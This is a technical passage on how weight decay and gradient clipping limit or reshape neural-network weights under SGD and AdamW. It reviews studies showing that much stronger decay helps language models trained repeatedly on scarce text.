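$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\mathrm{clip}(g_t,\tau)}{\lambda}\right)$$

so each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards a point in the ball of radius τ/λ. When the gradient is longer than τ, this is the point of the ball where a straight-line approximation of the loss is lowest. Moving part of the way towards that point at every step is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for minimising a function over a bounded set. When the gradient is shorter than τ, the step is an ordinary gradient step on the penalised loss.

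Full-batch training with clipping and weight decay can settle only where λw = −clip(g, τ). For a convex loss, this is the condition for minimising the loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², subject to the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ τ/λ.

Xie and Li proved the equivalence with Frank–Wolfe for updates that always have length 1. In that case only the constraint remains, and it is a ball of radius 1/λ. If the loss is convex with curvature at most H, the gradients are exact, training starts inside the ball and the learning rate follows a suitable schedule, the loss after t steps exceeds the constrained minimum by at most 8H/((t + 2)λ²). With H = 1 and λ = 0.1, getting within 0.01 of that minimum takes up to 80,000 steps. With noisy gradients the weights still stay in the ball, but clipping bias can change where training settles.

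The norm limit bounds the predictions of a linear model. With inputs of length 1 and a weight norm of at most 10, no prediction can exceed 10, so the model cannot fit a target of 1,000. A deep network with the same norm can produce larger outputs. The output of a ReLU network with L layers, no biases, no normalisation and inputs of length 1 is at most (R²/L)^(L/2), where R is the norm of all its weights together. For R = 10, this bound is 50 with two layers, 625 with four and 100,000 with ten.

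### Why the limit changes under Adam

Language-model training usually clips the gradient before Adam rescales it, so τ/λ is the wrong limit. If every gradient exceeds the threshold, halving τ halves both the clipped gradient and √v, the square root of the running average of its squares, so Adam's step stays the same. Its length then depends on the learning rate and the number of weights.

Xie and Li proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The result requires that β₁, Adam's momentum setting, not exceed β₂, the setting for the running average of squared gradients. With λ = 0.1, each weight can be at most 10 in absolute value, which allows a model with 1.4 billion weights a total norm of about 374,000, compared with 10 under clipped SGD with τ = 1.

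Weights can also exceed the limit before convergence, because a single Adam step can be larger than the learning rate. Xie and Li trained a small transformer with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight stayed within the limits of 1 and 0.5 when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, but exceeded them with the common default of β₂ = 0.999. They expect weights to stay well inside the limits when gradients are very noisy, since noise increases √v and shortens the steps.

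Values of λ are not directly comparable between papers that use different AdamW formulas. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, a 2026 study of text search models, uses the original formula, in which the learning rate α does not multiply the decay. The limit per weight is then α/λ instead of 1/λ. For α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.01 instead of 10.

### Networks that ignore the size of their weights

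The main objection to treating weight decay as a limit on capacity comes from normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights doubles its outputs, and the normalisation undoes the change. Limiting the norm of those weights therefore does not restrict which functions the network can represent.

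Decay still affects training by changing the effective learning rate. Doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged but halves the gradient. Each step is then half as long while the weights are twice as long, so it rotates them by only a quarter of the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to η/‖w‖². Because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, each step lengthens them slightly, and without decay the effective learning rate keeps falling.

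Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this in ResNet32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Without decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data. Decay kept it roughly constant between scheduled reductions and raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Applying decay only to the final layer, the one layer without batch normalisation, made little difference. In another run without decay, they rescaled every normalised layer after each pass to the norm it had in the run with decay. This closed almost all of the accuracy gap, and adding decay to the final layer closed the rest. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) likewise shows that rescaling the learning rate at each step completely reproduces the effect of decay in layers with weight normalisation.

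Clipping does not restore the capacity limit. Suppose every gradient in a normalised layer has length τ after clipping. Decay and the perpendicular steps balance when

$$\|w\|=\tau\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

and each step then turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians. For η = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the norm is 0.22, far below the limit of 10, and the angle is 2.6 degrees. The threshold τ cancels out of the angle, so the product of learning rate and decay controls how fast the function changes.

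*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) extends the objection to networks in general and concludes that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". In its experiments with repeated passes over image data, networks with decay still reached zero training error, but had lower test error than networks without it. Runs that ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss, differed in test error depending on the initial learning rate.

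Their explanation is that decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps cross-entropy from approaching zero and so keeps the gradients noisy. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on the network's Jacobian, and that the penalty's strength depends on both η and λ. The argument assumes that the slope of the loss is about the same for all examples. This assumption fails under squared loss if one residual is 1,000 and the others are 1.

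The view that weight decay limits capacity still holds for linear models and for layers without normalisation, including the output layer of most networks. For example, if the output layer receives 1,000 normalised features with a combined length of about 32 and its weight norm is at most 10, no prediction can exceed about 316, so the network cannot fit a target of 1,000. The finding that decay on the final layer hardly matters comes from class labels, which do not require large outputs.

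Decay can also limit the learned function more directly under other optimisers. For a linear network trained with one version of K-FAC, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature, Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that decay is equivalent to penalising how fast the output changes with the input. This penalty discourages narrow spikes. When VGG16, another image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, decay raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.8% under this version of K-FAC, but only from 83.2% to 84.9% under SGD.

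### Much stronger decay on repeated text

Language models usually train with λ = 0.1. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that this is far too weak when a large model makes repeated passes over a small text collection. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens, using AdamW and clipping the gradient norm at 1. The best decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the 300-million-weight model and 3.2 for the two largest, with 8 to 16 passes over the data.

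With λ = 0.1, the 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than one with 600 million weights. When weight decay was tuned, loss on new text kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match this.

By a rough calculation, decay of 0.1 would by itself shrink a weight by about 26% over the run, while decay of 3.2 would shrink it to less than 0.01% of its initial size. With batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, eight passes take about 6,000 steps. The learning rate for the largest model averaged about 0.0005, since it peaked at 0.001 and fell to zero. At the usual decay of 0.1, the run ends long before decay and the gradient steps can balance.

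Two groups have since replicated the benefit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a model with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with decay of 0.1 and 1.0, and chose the best model size and number of passes for each setting. The losses are comparable only within a row:

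| Study | Unique tokens | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, stronger decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (best achievable) | 200 million | 3.75 | 3.43 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 million | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 250 million | 3.14 | 3.01 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 500 million | 2.90 | 2.81 |

Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a formula in which each repeat of the data adds overfitting in proportion to the number of weights per unique token. Decay of 1.0 reduced this overfitting by about 70%. It also raised the loss in single-pass training, so it helps only when there is enough computing power to repeat the data. With 500 million tokens and the smaller of two computing budgets, a decay of 1.0 did slightly worse than 0.1. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same dependence on repetition, with a best decay of up to 1.6 for a model of only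 30 million weights.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, partly disputes the importance of tuning weight decay. For a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on a billion tokens, tuning was important with batches of 512 sequences. But batches of 64 gave the lowest loss, and with them a decay of 0.3 was best after one pass and remained best throughout. Kim and colleagues also used batches of 64, but they trained a model of similar size on a fifth as much text, and Min agrees that decay matters more when data are scarcer.

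Min's result fits the view that decay works partly through gradient noise, since small batches already add noise. Min also found that adding decay to the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens at the input and output, lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.951 at batch size 64. This suggests a more direct effect, because the output embeddings multiply the network's final features and their size therefore changes the predictions.

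Results from single-pass training also suggest that weight decay does more than reduce overfitting. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues found that decay of 0.5 to 1.0 gave the lowest loss at 20 tokens per weight, in contrast to the single-pass results of Lovelace and colleagues. At 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest loss of the values tested, but the model trained with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Decay seems to matter little when applied during later training itself. Kim and colleagues found that it did not help when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a minimal and noisy effect.

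### Average loss and the largest errors

These experiments compare average loss or benchmark accuracy, which reveal little about extreme errors. A loss of 20 on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.002 to the average, while strong decay lowered the average by 0.32 in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring the extremes. They compared the per-token losses of two 1.4-billion-parameter models on 10 million tokens of new text. One of the models also trained on text with some words masked out. Masking lowered the loss by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens and raised it by at least 1 on 5.4%, so its benefit was spread over many tokens. The comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay because both models used strong decay.

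Strong decay could plausibly reduce the largest losses by keeping the output scores small. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, no token's loss can exceed about 31. Testing whether strong decay has this effect would require comparing the highest per-token losses under weak and strong decay. For numerical targets that are wrong by 1,000, the test would also have to vary the clipping method, because batch clipping and per-sample clipping produce very different fits in the two-weight example.
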